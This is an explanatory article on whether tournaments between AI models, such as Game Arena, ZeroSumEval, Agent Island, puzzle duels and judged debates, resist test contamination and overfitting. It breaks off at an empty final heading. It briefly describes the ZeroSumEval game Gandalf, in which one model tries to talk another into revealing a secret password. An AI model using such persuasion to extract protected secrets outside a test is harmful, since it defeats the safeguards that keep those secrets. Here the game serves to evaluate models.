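# Are tournaments between AI models immune to contamination and overfitting?

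## How a tournament ranks models, and what is claimed for it

In a tournament between AI models, language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude play against one another, and the organisers rank them by the results. Some tournaments use chess or poker. In others, the models negotiate, debate, vote each other out of a game or set each other mathematics problems. A model scores by beating its opponents rather than by answering a fixed list of questions.

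Developers more often measure language models with benchmarks than with tournaments. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers that any laboratory can run. They are cheap and easy to repeat, but they become less reliable over time because laboratories train their models on text from the web, where test questions are also published. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data included test material, or something close enough to give away the answers. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) notes that rewording or translating the questions is not enough to prevent this. The effect shows when models are tested on new questions of the same kind. When researchers wrote new questions for GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set, according to a summary in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). A survey, *Reward Modeling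 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), points out that new problems can end up in training data too.

Benchmarks also reach saturation, the point at which every good model gets nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) notes that most leading models scored above 90% on GSM8K by 2025, and a public leaderboard that had relied on it switched to harder competition problems.

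Overfitting is a related problem that can occur without a leak. A model overfits when it does well on the tests or opponents seen in training and clearly worse on others of the same kind. A laboratory that keeps whichever version of its model scores best on the same benchmark will gradually overfit to that benchmark, even if nobody trains on its questions. One symptom is sensitivity to details that should not matter. *EsoLang-Bench* cites a finding that shuffling the multiple-choice answers in MMLU, a broad academic exam, can cut a model's accuracy by up to 13%.

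On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 announcement of its own tournament platform, says that human judging solves memorisation and saturation, but that human preferences are subjective. Games also compare models live, but the rules determine the winner.

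### Playing to learn and playing to measure

Long before language models, AI researchers used games mostly to train systems rather than rank them. In self-play, a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go to a superhuman level this way. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make moves that had led to wins more likely. Self-play can also serve as a test, but its main use is training.

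A tournament used for measurement changes the models' ratings but not their weights. A league is a standing tournament of this kind, in which many players meet repeatedly and the organisers rank them from the results. Its field is the set of players entered at a given time. Training can also take the form of a league, with many versions of a system playing one another. Whether the models in a league are learning depends on whether their weights are updated after the games.

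### One league from match to ranking

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. The knockout was an exhibition. The models were measured in a separate league, played mostly off camera, which Kaggle's product manager Meg Risdal told SiliconANGLE (2025) would be the "rigorous benchmark". Google announced more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, but the organisers later put the number at 40 or more per pairing, in a description quoted by Chessdom.

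The league has since grown. In November 2026 it had ten games, 39 models from four companies and 147,015 completed matches (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile*). Besides chess and poker, the games include checkers, Four in a Row, a bargaining game, and a word-clue game in which two copies of one model team up against two copies of another. Each model plays through a harness, the software around a model in a test: prompt, move parser, retries, memory and time limits.

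Each pair of models first plays a quota of matches in each game, 40 for chess and 200 for poker, with each model taking the first seat in half of them. Where the seat can matter, the organisers run the same random starting conditions twice with the seats swapped. In Dark Hex, for example, a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games.

Few pairs play their full quota of games. Roughly every four minutes, a scheduling program refits the ratings and calculates the confidence level for which model in each pair is stronger. Above 95% confidence, the pair's quota starts to shrink, slowly at first, with 78% of it remaining at 98% confidence. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used about 96% of their quota, and pairs 500 or more points apart used about 16%. The organisers estimate that the full quotas would have cost $3.81 million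 in model fees. Actual spending was $1.44 million, most of it on poker.

Each finished match then becomes a single record of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw or 0 for a loss, whatever the margin. A hundred hands of poker produce one record, and so does one game of chess. The organisers discard matches in which a model played itself, since these don't show which model is better.

### The arithmetic of a rating

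To turn a heap of such records into a ranking, Game Arena uses the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess players. An Elo rating is a number per player, such that the difference between two numbers predicts the expected score between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The expected score is the average number of points per game, with a draw worth half. For a player rated 100 points above an opponent, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger player should collect 64% of the points. The expected share is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. Predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating changes none of them. A model's 400 in one league therefore cannot be compared with a human's 400 in a chess club.

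The underlying statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, gives each player one hidden strength and is fitted to all results at once. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, then A beats B with probability a/(a + b). The Elo formula makes the same predictions on a different scale, where a player's rating is 400 times the base-ten logarithm of its strength.

If A has won 16 games against B and lost 9, the simplest fit gives them strengths in the ratio 16 to 9, which predicts that A wins 64% of their games. On the Elo scale, that ratio is a gap of almost exactly 100 points. If B also beats C 16 to 9, the fit places A 200 points above C and predicts that A will win 76% of their games, although A and C have never met. Much of the method's appeal is that it can rank players who have not all played each other, but this assumes that rating gaps add up along a chain of opponents.

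In a real league no set of strengths reproduces every pair's record exactly, so the fit looks for the strengths that make the whole body of results most probable. At that point a neat condition holds for each model:

points scored = sum over opponents of (games against that opponent × predicted score)

The left side is the model's actual score. The right side is the score that the fitted strengths predict for the matches it played. Game Arena's program starts with all strengths equal and adjusts them until the two sides agree for every model, to within a tiny tolerance. For the overall ranking, it first weights the records so that each of the ten games counts equally. Otherwise poker, with almost 30,000 matches, would outweigh chess, with fewer than 9,000.

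Chess federations use a simpler method. After each game, they add to each player's rating a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 20, a player rated 100 points above their opponent gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a defeat. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, give the usual interpretation of this procedure as a way to estimate a Bradley-Terry model with fixed strengths, one game at a time. Updating game by game has a drawback for AI leagues, because the same games in a different order can produce different ratings. Khan and colleagues prefer to fit all the games at once for that reason, and because a language model's skill, unlike a human player's, doesn't change unless its weights do.

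In the November 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon on 361 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 356. At those ratings, Carbon should take about 59% of the points in games against Argon, while Argon and Fable should split theirs almost evenly. The margins of error for Argon and Fable overlap. The organisers calculate these margins by resampling the match records 500 times and refitting the ratings each time. Plomecka and colleagues say the ratings hold only for the pool of models and set of games that produced them.

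### Two other designs

ZeroSumEval, which Khan and colleagues built, is closer to a software kit than to a standing league. Its seven games include chess, poker and Liar's Dice. In Debate the models argue, in Gandalf one model tries to talk another into revealing a secret password, and in MathQuiz and PyJail one model sets a challenge that the other must solve. In MathQuiz the program picks a random whole number up to 1,000 and gives it to one model, which must write a problem with that answer. To screen out nonsense, the program then hides the number and makes the same model solve its own problem before the opponent sees it. The team ran more than 7,000 matches, pairing each of 13 models with every other, and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. The harness also affects the results, since a model gets up to five attempts at a valid move in chess and loses the game if it cannot produce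 a legal one.

Agent Island, by Connacher Murphy of Stanford University, is modeled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a pitch to the group and vote one player out. The last two then plead their case to the five eliminated players, who choose the winner. A player who betrays everybody may reach the final but face a hostile jury.

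For seven-player games, Murphy uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two players. An AI model's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of all seven strengths. With two players, this reduces to a/(a + b). In 999 games among 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an estimated strength of 5.64, where 1 is the value assumed for a model before any results. Against six opponents of strength 1, it would win 5.64/11.64 of its games, or 48%, compared with one in seven by chance. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, against opponents of varying strength. Each game yields little information because only first place earns anything, and Murphy concedes that this slows the ranking.

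### Resistant, not immune

Google's announcement of Game Arena says that existing benchmarks make it hard to know whether models are "actually solving problems or just remembering answers they've already seen". It says that in games "difficulty increases with the opponent's intelligence", and that games give "a robust signal" of a model's "general problem-solving intelligence". When Game Arena added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf in February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) repeated the point about difficulty and said that mastering diverse games demonstrates "proficiency across distinct cognitive skills".

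Khan and colleagues write that their benchmarks "resist saturation". They make a stronger claim about memorisation, saying that a model that merely recites is "penalized naturally by threat of exploitation from opposing players". Murphy uses "Saturation- and Contamination-Resistant" in the title and even milder wording in the text: "mitigate" for both problems and "limiting the risk" for contamination.

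Smaller projects make similar claims, and none of them claims immunity. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between two models with a hidden map, the designers keep the source code private and generate a new map for every match, but write that they "do not claim this eliminates contamination entirely". A capable model could still bring general game-playing habits from elsewhere. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a set of video games for models that can read images, "substantially mitigates" the risk, according to its designers. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), which describes a series of contests modelled on the television drama *Squid Game*, uses the strongest wording and speaks of "neutralizing" the leakage of background knowledge about the test.

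"Resistant" still combines at least four claims, and a tournament could meet one but fail another. For example, a league of newly invented games might leave models nothing to memorise but measure only their skill at those games.

**There are no stored answers to memorise.** Khan and colleagues argue that each match follows its own path through "an almost infinite space of move trajectories", so a model cannot have seen it before. If that is right, a model should play about as well after a change to the rules or starting position of a famous game, because it does not rely on remembered games.

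**There is no ceiling.** A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but in a league a better model can always beat the current leader and gain a higher rating. Murphy adds that if successive models stop improving at the game, the leaders will trade wins. Some games also have a ceiling. Perfect play in checkers always ends in a draw, and the first player can always win Four in a Row. Two perfect Four in a Row players who alternate going first would each win the games they start, and no third player could rise above them by playing better.

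**One claim is that nobody can tune to opponents that keep changing.** Murphy contrasts a fixed set of tasks with "other adaptive agents", and *Age of LLM* rotates its opponents through a pool of 15 models. Opponents react to moves during a match, and the field changes when new models enter. Between those arrivals, each opponent is a frozen set of weights, and anyone can pay to practise against many of them. The natural check is to test a player against a held-out opponent, one it did not meet in training or tuning. A player that has learned the game should do about as well against it as against familiar opponents of the same strength.

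**The ranking measures general skill.** This is the most ambitious of the four claims, and Google states it most openly, in its phrase about general problem-solving intelligence. Plomecka and colleagues more cautiously write that their overall ranking assumes a single strength can sum up a model's play across all ten games. Their own tables show that a model's rank can vary widely between games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first of 39 models overall and first in chess, but last in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players take turns drawing lines to close off squares.

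## What can still be memorised in a game

The claim that a tournament leaves a model no stored answers to memorise is the easiest of the four to test. A game has no answer key, but training data can still contain opening theory, recorded games, published solutions, practice runs in the tournament's own software, and logs of earlier matches. Debates and puzzle duels have different leaks because the models write the material.

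### Openings and recorded games

Chess players have recorded and analysed their games for centuries, and much of that writing is now on the web. A model can memorise the first few moves of a match from it, because those moves have usually been played before. Khan and colleagues are right, though, that a complete match is almost certain to be new.

In *Game Arena*, the organisers' technical report on their first three games, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) noticed that all the models favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. To find out whether the ranking depended on this habit, they reran the chess league with the same 11 models, starting each game from one of the 20 most popular pairs of opening moves on Lichess, a free chess site. Only the top two models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, swapped places, and their margins of error overlapped both times. However,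 the models have probably read a great deal about those 20 openings too, so the test rules out dependence on one favourite opening but not on memorised openings in general.

To see where games were decided, the organisers also used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate each side's winning chances after every move. The models stayed roughly level through the opening and drew apart in the middle of the game. In games with many illegal move attempts, only about 10–20% of those attempts came in the first half, which the organisers put down partly to memorised openings. Most models seem to get through the opening about equally well from memory, and the rating differences seem to come from later play.

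Poker has published theory, including charts of which starting hands to play, and Game Arena prompts models to follow game theory unless they see a weakness to exploit. But a model can evidently read a theory in training and still not apply it. In the ten-model poker league, the share of hands that a model raised when first to act ranged from 53% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98% for GPT-5 mini, and both lost chips overall. If the models had all been playing from the same memorised charts, they would have played their opening hands alike.

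### Unfamiliar chess positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested how well models play as positions become less familiar. They used three groups of 500 positions. Each position in the first group had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second group, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and kept only positions missing from the database. For the third, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing positions that a normal game would almost never reach.

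Each model had to name the best move. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of those reached by random play and 51.6% of those with scattered pieces. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning off, were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who had fully learned them should not break them more often in unfamiliar ones.

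Nearly half of Claude's recorded illegal moves were unreadable answers, which the researchers counted as illegal and which made up 14.4% of all its answers. The overall pattern held when the researchers scored the same moves in a second notation, which the models had supplied in the same reply.

The quality of the moves also fell, but strange positions may be harder to play. Pleiss and colleagues measured quality by the average loss per move in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), according to the chess engine Stockfish. Even Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained by self-play without human games, lost an average of 4 centipawns per move in its best group of positions and 54 in its worst.

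More reasoning helps a great deal. In randomly played positions, the published averages imply that GPT-5 lost about 490 centipawns per move at minimal effort and about 72 at moderate effort, with an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. At moderate effort, it lost 12 per move in familiar positions and 299 in scattered ones. Tournament games probably fall between the familiar and randomly played positions, since players who are trying to win reach more normal positions than random movers do. The models in the study are no longer the strongest. In the chess ratings that Plomecka and colleagues published in November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 is about 1,600 points below Gemini 4 Carbon.

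Another way to make memorised openings useless is to shuffle the pieces on the back row before play, as in the variant Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, took a network with the same basic architecture as a language model and trained it only on chess, using more than 500 million positions from online games, each labelled with the move Stockfish rated best. In Chess960, more than 99% of the network's moves were legal. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and bots, its rating was about the same in both games, 1550 and 1571.

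The researchers attribute this to Stockfish searching for the best move in the same way from any start, whereas human players also depend on memorised openings. If so, the network did worse only against opponents that did not share its reliance on memorised openings. In a league made up entirely of language models, a change of opening might likewise hurt all of them about equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Game Arena's stable ranking is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on memory, provided the models rely on it to a similar degree. Matches against an outside opponent that calculates its moves, such as Stockfish, would be a better test of that reliance.

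A game can also be disguised, but models often recognise it anyway. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, rewrote tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers. Players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The nine numbers fit into a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds 5 to every number and sets the target at 30.

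Four of the six small and mid-sized models chose optimal moves at least as often in the harder version as on an ordinary board. The share of optimal moves fell from 90% to 78% for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and from 88% to 79% for GPT-5 nano. Summaries of the models' reasoning often mention tic-tac-toe by name, so memory could still have helped. Only about a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's summaries for the harder version named the game, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. It must have worked out most of those moves, unless it recognised the game without the summaries mentioning it.

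### Solved games

A game is solved once someone has worked out the result of perfect play and a strategy that secures it. Plomecka and colleagues list two of Game Arena's ten games as solved: Four in a Row since 1988 and checkers since 2007. Researchers have also solved some small boards of Dots and Boxes and chess endings with up to seven pieces. The two-player poker variant with fixed bet sizes is solved for practical purposes, but Game Arena plays the no-limit variant, which remains unsolved.

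Even when a solution is public, a model may not be able to use it. A solution to Four in a Row or checkers consists of a correct reply to everything the opponent might do, which is far too much to learn from a few pages of text. Rada and Lisý tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GLM-5.2 on Connect Four, the commercial version of Four in a Row. Each model played ten games against a search program that simulates 5,000 continuations before it moves. The models went first in half of the games, and the first player can force a win with perfect play. They lost all 30 games, on average after about ten moves of their own.

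Nim, a game in which players take objects from piles, has a much shorter solution. Its core rule is to write the size of each pile in binary and move so that every column contains an even number of 1s. Piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 become 001, 011, 101 and 111. The right-hand column has four 1s and the other two have two each, so every column is already even and the player who moves first loses against perfect play. The same three models that failed at Connect Four played Nim perfectly, as did three of the six smaller ones. Whether they remembered the rule or worked it out, Nim can no longer distinguish between them.

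Checkers has not reached that point. In Game Arena's November 2026 results, the checkers ratings of the 39 models still spread over 1,375 points.

### Practice in the test environment

Game Arena's organisers publish the prompts, the scoring scripts and the programs that run the games, so any laboratory can have a model play thousands of games under near-tournament conditions before entering it in the league. Game files can also get into training data unintentionally. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) found the text adventure Zork and related games in C4, a large collection of web text used for training. They also found traces of TextWorld, a program that generates such games, in a similar collection of code.

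Alrashed and colleagues also measured how much training on a game improves a model's play. They built TCG-Bench, a card game in the style of *Magic: The Gathering*. They trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of strong play with comments on the moves, mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. The model's win rate against a computer opponent rose from 16% to 30%.

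The researchers call this contamination, but a person who studied 2,000 examples of a card game would improve too, and nobody would call that cheating. The gain is also less impressive than it sounds. They report that the language models they tested did worse than a player that picks legal moves at random, so SmolLM3 may have improved partly by correcting systematic errors. Reading the models' answers more leniently had a similar effect without any training, raising the much larger Qwen3-235B from about 20% to about 33% against a somewhat weaker opponent.

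Such practice has taught a model something about the game if the model also plays better with unfamiliar cards. If its advantage disappears as soon as the cards or prompts change, it has overfitted. Google's claim about general problem-solving needs a harder test, in which the model improves at games it never practised. The SmolLM3 experiment tested the model only on the game it had trained on.

A model trained for one task can score very well on a narrow test. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a tiny model with 25 million parameters, on 13.3 million chess puzzle positions and their best moves. KinGPT found a correct move in 82% of the positions in 300 new checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger that had trained on a wide range of chess writing and games, did so in 28%. KinGPT could do nothing except solve chess puzzles, but it had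 not memorised the answers, because Tang had removed the test positions from its training data.

Tang trained a second version on about 55,000 positions from complete games between chess engines. It found a correct move in 2% of the puzzle positions and produced a legal one in 28%. This version had less than a two-hundredth as much training data as the first, so comparing them is not a fair test of whether skill carries over from games to puzzles.

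Practice can also improve a model's play without changing its weights. Rada and Lisý gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its past games of tic-tac-toe and had it review each game move by move and write down rules for itself. Its play against a perfect opponent improved, again in the game it had practised.

A model that does much better in one game than in a similar one may have had special practice at it. In Game Arena's November 2026 results, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks 6th of 39 in chess and 23rd in checkers, while Claude Opus 5 ranks 26th in chess and 6th in checkers. Players can see the whole board in both games, and a general ability to plan ahead should help in each. Extra chess in Google's training data would explain these rankings, but so would many other differences between the two models, and outsiders cannot inspect either model's training data.

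### Match logs as training data

Published match records let other researchers check a league's results, but future models can also be trained on them. With their technical report, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released the moves, the models' answers and, where available, the models' written reasoning. The poker league had 900,000 hands and the Werewolf league about 31,500 games. The organisers were still updating the public datasets in November 2026.

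These files contain few answers to copy, because a recorded move helps directly only when the same position comes up again, which happens often in chess openings but rarely in poker. A later model could still learn the wording of the prompts, the accepted answer format and the way strong players explain their choices. 2,000 similar examples of strong play with comments were enough to raise SmolLM3's win rate. Logs also show the habits of particular opponents, so a model could overfit to those players rather than to the game.

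How much a model would gain from training on the Game Arena logs is an open question. Researchers could test this fairly easily by fine-tuning an open model on the logs and entering it in the league alongside the original.

### New rules and hidden cards

The most direct remedy is to play a game that nobody has written about, or at least to change a familiar one. Game Arena's organisers changed Werewolf, although their aim was to balance the two sides. Under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of trial games in which Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats. They had a simple strategy in which the Seer, who can check one player's role each night, immediately reveals that they are the Seer, and the Doctor protects them every night. The organisers then barred the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights running, so a model that has memorised this strategy can no longer use it. Together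 with several other changes, the new rule cut the villagers' win rate to 57%.

In TCG-Bench, Alrashed and colleagues take the idea further by publishing a card game's engine but keeping secret the 30 cards on which they rank models. The engine contains the turn order, the types of card and the conditions for winning. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the opponent's to zero using Champions, which stay in play and attack, Spells, which work once, and Tricks, which react to events. Someone who has studied the engine still does not know what the hidden cards do or how they combine. The researchers also publish a separate set of cards for others to experiment with.

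The models do not play one another in TCG-Bench. Their opponent is a program that tries out every legal move by playing k random games from that point to the end:

score(move) = (sum of the outcomes of the k random games) / k

The program then makes the move with the highest score. A larger k makes the program stronger, so the designers can raise the difficulty as models improve. The models' average win rate fell from 36% at k = 1 to 13% at k = 5 and 2.5% at k = 1,000. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.31 between size and performance.

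Low scores on a new game do not show how much of models' performance on old games comes from memory, because the models may just be bad at this kind of game. The designers also offer the same cards in Arabic and report that some models do much worse in that language, but their figures conflict. For Qwen3-32B at k = 5, a chart shows win rates of 21.5% in English and 11.2% in Arabic, while the full results list 17.5% for both.

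More fundamentally, the designers cannot hide the cards from the players, because the prompt has to include the card texts for a model to know what each card does. With an open model, the organisers can download the weights and run every game on their own machines. But GPT, Gemini and Grok run on their providers' servers, so each request sends the texts to the company that will train the next version. The analysis of playing styles alone covers 500 games by GPT models and 1,500 by Gemini models. The texts may end up in training data, depending on how each provider handles its customers' requests, which the organisers cannot check.

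Alrashed and colleagues concede that "immunity is not provable" and plan to switch to new cards if they suspect a leak. In their own tests against the same opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and about 19% with the public ones. A new set can therefore change the difficulty considerably, which casts doubt on their claim that results would remain comparable over time. This would be less of a problem in a league, since both players in a match would face the same new cards, but the organisers would still have to pay for a new round of matches.

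## When the opponent writes the test

Organisers who write test material in advance have to keep it secret, which is difficult. Some tournaments avoid the problem by having the models write the questions. Their designers like to cite a 1535 contest between the mathematicians Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia, which Xu, Jin and colleagues retell in *MathDuels* (2026). Each man left thirty problems with a notary, and the other had fifty days to solve them. Tartaglia solved all thirty he was given, and Fior solved none.

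### Puzzle duels

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) have two models set each other programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short piece of Python code that takes an input and returns true or false, and a solution is any input for which it returns true. In one puzzle, the solver must find two positive whole numbers u and v, with v greater than 10^17, such that u² − 61v² = 1. Anyone can check a proposed pair by running the code, but finding one takes some mathematics.

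In each round, the proposer privately writes a puzzle and a solution, and the program runs that solution. If the solution fails, the opponent gets the point. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a point this way with the puzzle above because it made a multiplication error, though it had the right method. If the solution works, the opponent sees the puzzle's code and looks for any input that makes it return true. The proposer scores if the opponent fails, and the round is a draw if the opponent succeeds. The roles alternate for 14 rounds, and the model with more points wins. Both models see the earlier puzzles and results, so a proposer can adjust the difficulty.

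Solving a puzzle earns no points, so the ranking depends mostly on skill at setting puzzles. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 models, with every pair meeting six times, for about $2,350 in model fees. Opponents solved 56% of the 12,852 puzzles and failed to solve 16%. The other 28% were invalid because the proposer's own solution was wrong. GPT-5.4 won 60% of its rounds as proposer and came first with a rating of 1746. GPT-5.5 won 38% and came second with 1445. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved about 70% of the valid puzzles it faced but won less than 2% of its rounds as proposer.

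These ratings were similar across repeat runs. Henniger and Poesia compared them with five public benchmarks using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. They also recalculated the correlation with each model left out in turn.

| Benchmark | Content | Models compared | Correlation | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written academic questions | 14 | 0.69 | 0.61–0.78 |
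| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 13 | 0.84 | 0.79–0.89 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering tasks | 14 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.78 |
| TextQuests | Text adventure games | 14 | 0.77 | 0.71–0.84 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 17 | 0.77 | 0.72–0.81 |

No single model accounts for the agreement, although the margins of error are wide with so few models. For Humanity's Last Exam, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.91. Henniger and Poesia tested 15 correlations because they also calculated separate ratings for proposing and solving. By their own figures, five of the 15 are not significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for running many tests at once, although they write that all 15 are. The adjusted p-values for the overall rating are 0.098 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.057 for SWE-Bench Pro, both above the usual limit of 0.05. All 15 correlations remain significant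 after a milder correction.

The correlations suggest that puzzle duels and the benchmarks measure related things, but they are weak evidence about contamination. If leaked questions had inflated some models' benchmark scores, a contamination-resistant tournament should rank those models lower than the benchmarks do. The models also range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and almost any sensible test would put models that far apart in roughly the same order.

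### A model trained on the answers

A more direct test is to contaminate a model on purpose and see whether it does better in the tournament. Cao and Zhao did this in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (July 2025), using debates instead of puzzles.

The debates use 50 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with the wrong answer options removed. In each debate, one model receives the official answer and defends it. The other is told that this answer has been rejected and must argue for an alternative. A judge model, which is not told which answer is official, picks the winner after two to five rounds. If it still cannot decide, the defender wins. Each pair of models debates every question twice, swapping roles, for a total of 100 debates.

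Eleven reference models played 5,500 debates this way, with GPT-4o as judge. In the resulting ranking, most models moved only one or two places from their rank by plain accuracy. DeepSeek V3 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet for first place, and Mixtral 8×7B moved the most, rising from tenth to seventh.

Cao and Zhao then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the test questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%, which would have put it ahead of all eleven reference models. But it won only 46% of its debates against the original version. Against DeepSeek V3, it won 16%, compared with 17% for the original. It did slightly better as the defender (26%, up from 22%) and worse as the challenger (6%, down from 12%).

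Cao and Zhao conclude that the fine-tuned model got worse at debating, but the differences are too small to show that. In 100 debates between equal players, chance alone can easily move the result by ten percentage points in either direction. The fall from 12% to 6% is a difference of three debates out of 50. The results do show that no gain close to the 32-point gain in accuracy carried over to debating.

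The format makes such a gain unlikely. The defender receives the official answer, so memorising it gives no advantage, and the challenger has to argue against it. This protects against leaked answers, but does so by testing a different skill. A model could still train on arguments about the same questions, and the 5,500 debates that Cao and Zhao planned to publish for use with later models would supply many of them.

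With one small model, the experiment can show that a leak large enough to put a model at the top of an accuracy table need not help it in a debate. This may not hold for larger models, which might learn the reasoning behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. The experiment also doesn't establish whether any loss of debating skill comes from memorisation or is a side effect of fine-tuning. Testing a copy of Llama fine-tuned on 50 unrelated questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

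### The judge's influence

In a puzzle duel, the code checks whether an answer is right. Debates need a judge, and a different judge might produce a different ranking. To test this, Cao and Zhao had seven models judge separate tournaments among the same four debaters. Six judges produced the same order, including the Llama model trained on the test questions. The seventh, Mistral 7B, often failed to give its verdicts in the required format, so the program defaulted to a win for the defender, and all four debaters finished with between 149 and 151 wins.

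The gaps between debaters depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the strongest debater won 233 debates and the weakest 61. With the original Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 167 and 127. Some judges were also debaters, but they do not seem to have favoured themselves. GPT-4o mini awarded itself 192 wins, for example, and GPT-4o awarded it 191. The four debaters differed a lot in ability, though, and judges might disagree more about models that are closer in ability.

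A judge's preferences can also contradict one another. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judge models compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. Sometimes the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, this happened for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened for 21% to 23%.

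These circles arise partly because judges are swayed by which answer they read first. Xu, Ruis and colleagues therefore had each pair judged in both orders and averaged the results. They then found no circles in the overall win rates of 20 models, probably because the contradictory verdicts were too few to affect those rates. The ranking still depended on which model served as the fixed opponent for all the others. To avoid this, they had every model meet every other and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help less. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier work tried six versions of the prompt with limited success. All these circles come from the judge, but players can also beat each other in a circle when fixed rules decide the winner.

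Another remedy is to have a committee of models pick the winner. In *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model writes the questions. Two others answer them, criticise each other's answers and ask each other follow-up questions. The five highest-ranked models, excluding the debaters and models from their families, then judge the debate. Each judge reads the others' verdicts and may change its own before the final vote.

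With this discussion, the chance that two randomly chosen judges agreed rose from 53% to 64%. But judges who read each other's verdicts may simply be following the majority, so more agreement does not necessarily mean better judgments. Agreement with human voters is a better check. Among nine models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 88.3% without the discussion and 91.7% with it. With so few models, two swaps between neighbours in the ranking are enough to produce that difference.

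### Models that grade one another

In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models write, answer and grade the questions. Each model in turn writes a question and a reference answer, and the other seven answer it. The models then grade one another's answers, but not their own, by ranking them in mathematics and giving each one up to 100 points in programming. The researchers ran this procedure five times in each subject, with eight new questions per run.

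The paper measures stability by top-k consistency, the average overlap between the sets of top k models in different runs. For the top four in mathematics, it was 70.7%. The paper calls this high, but two random selections of four models out of eight share half their members on average, so 70.7% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For first place alone, the figure was 43%. Eight questions per run are probably too few for a stable ranking. The overall rankings agreed better with outside benchmarks, with correlations of 0.74 for MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 0.93 for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

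Even without self-grading, models could favour others from the same company. OpenAI's three models gave each other's programming answers an average of 79.9 points and other models' answers 70.9. Guo and colleagues note that OpenAI's models may also just have been better at the task. Across all graders, OpenAI's models averaged 77.5 points and the other five 70.1, which suggests that ability explains most of the gap. Any favouritism seems to have added only a point or two.

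### Old problems in new wording

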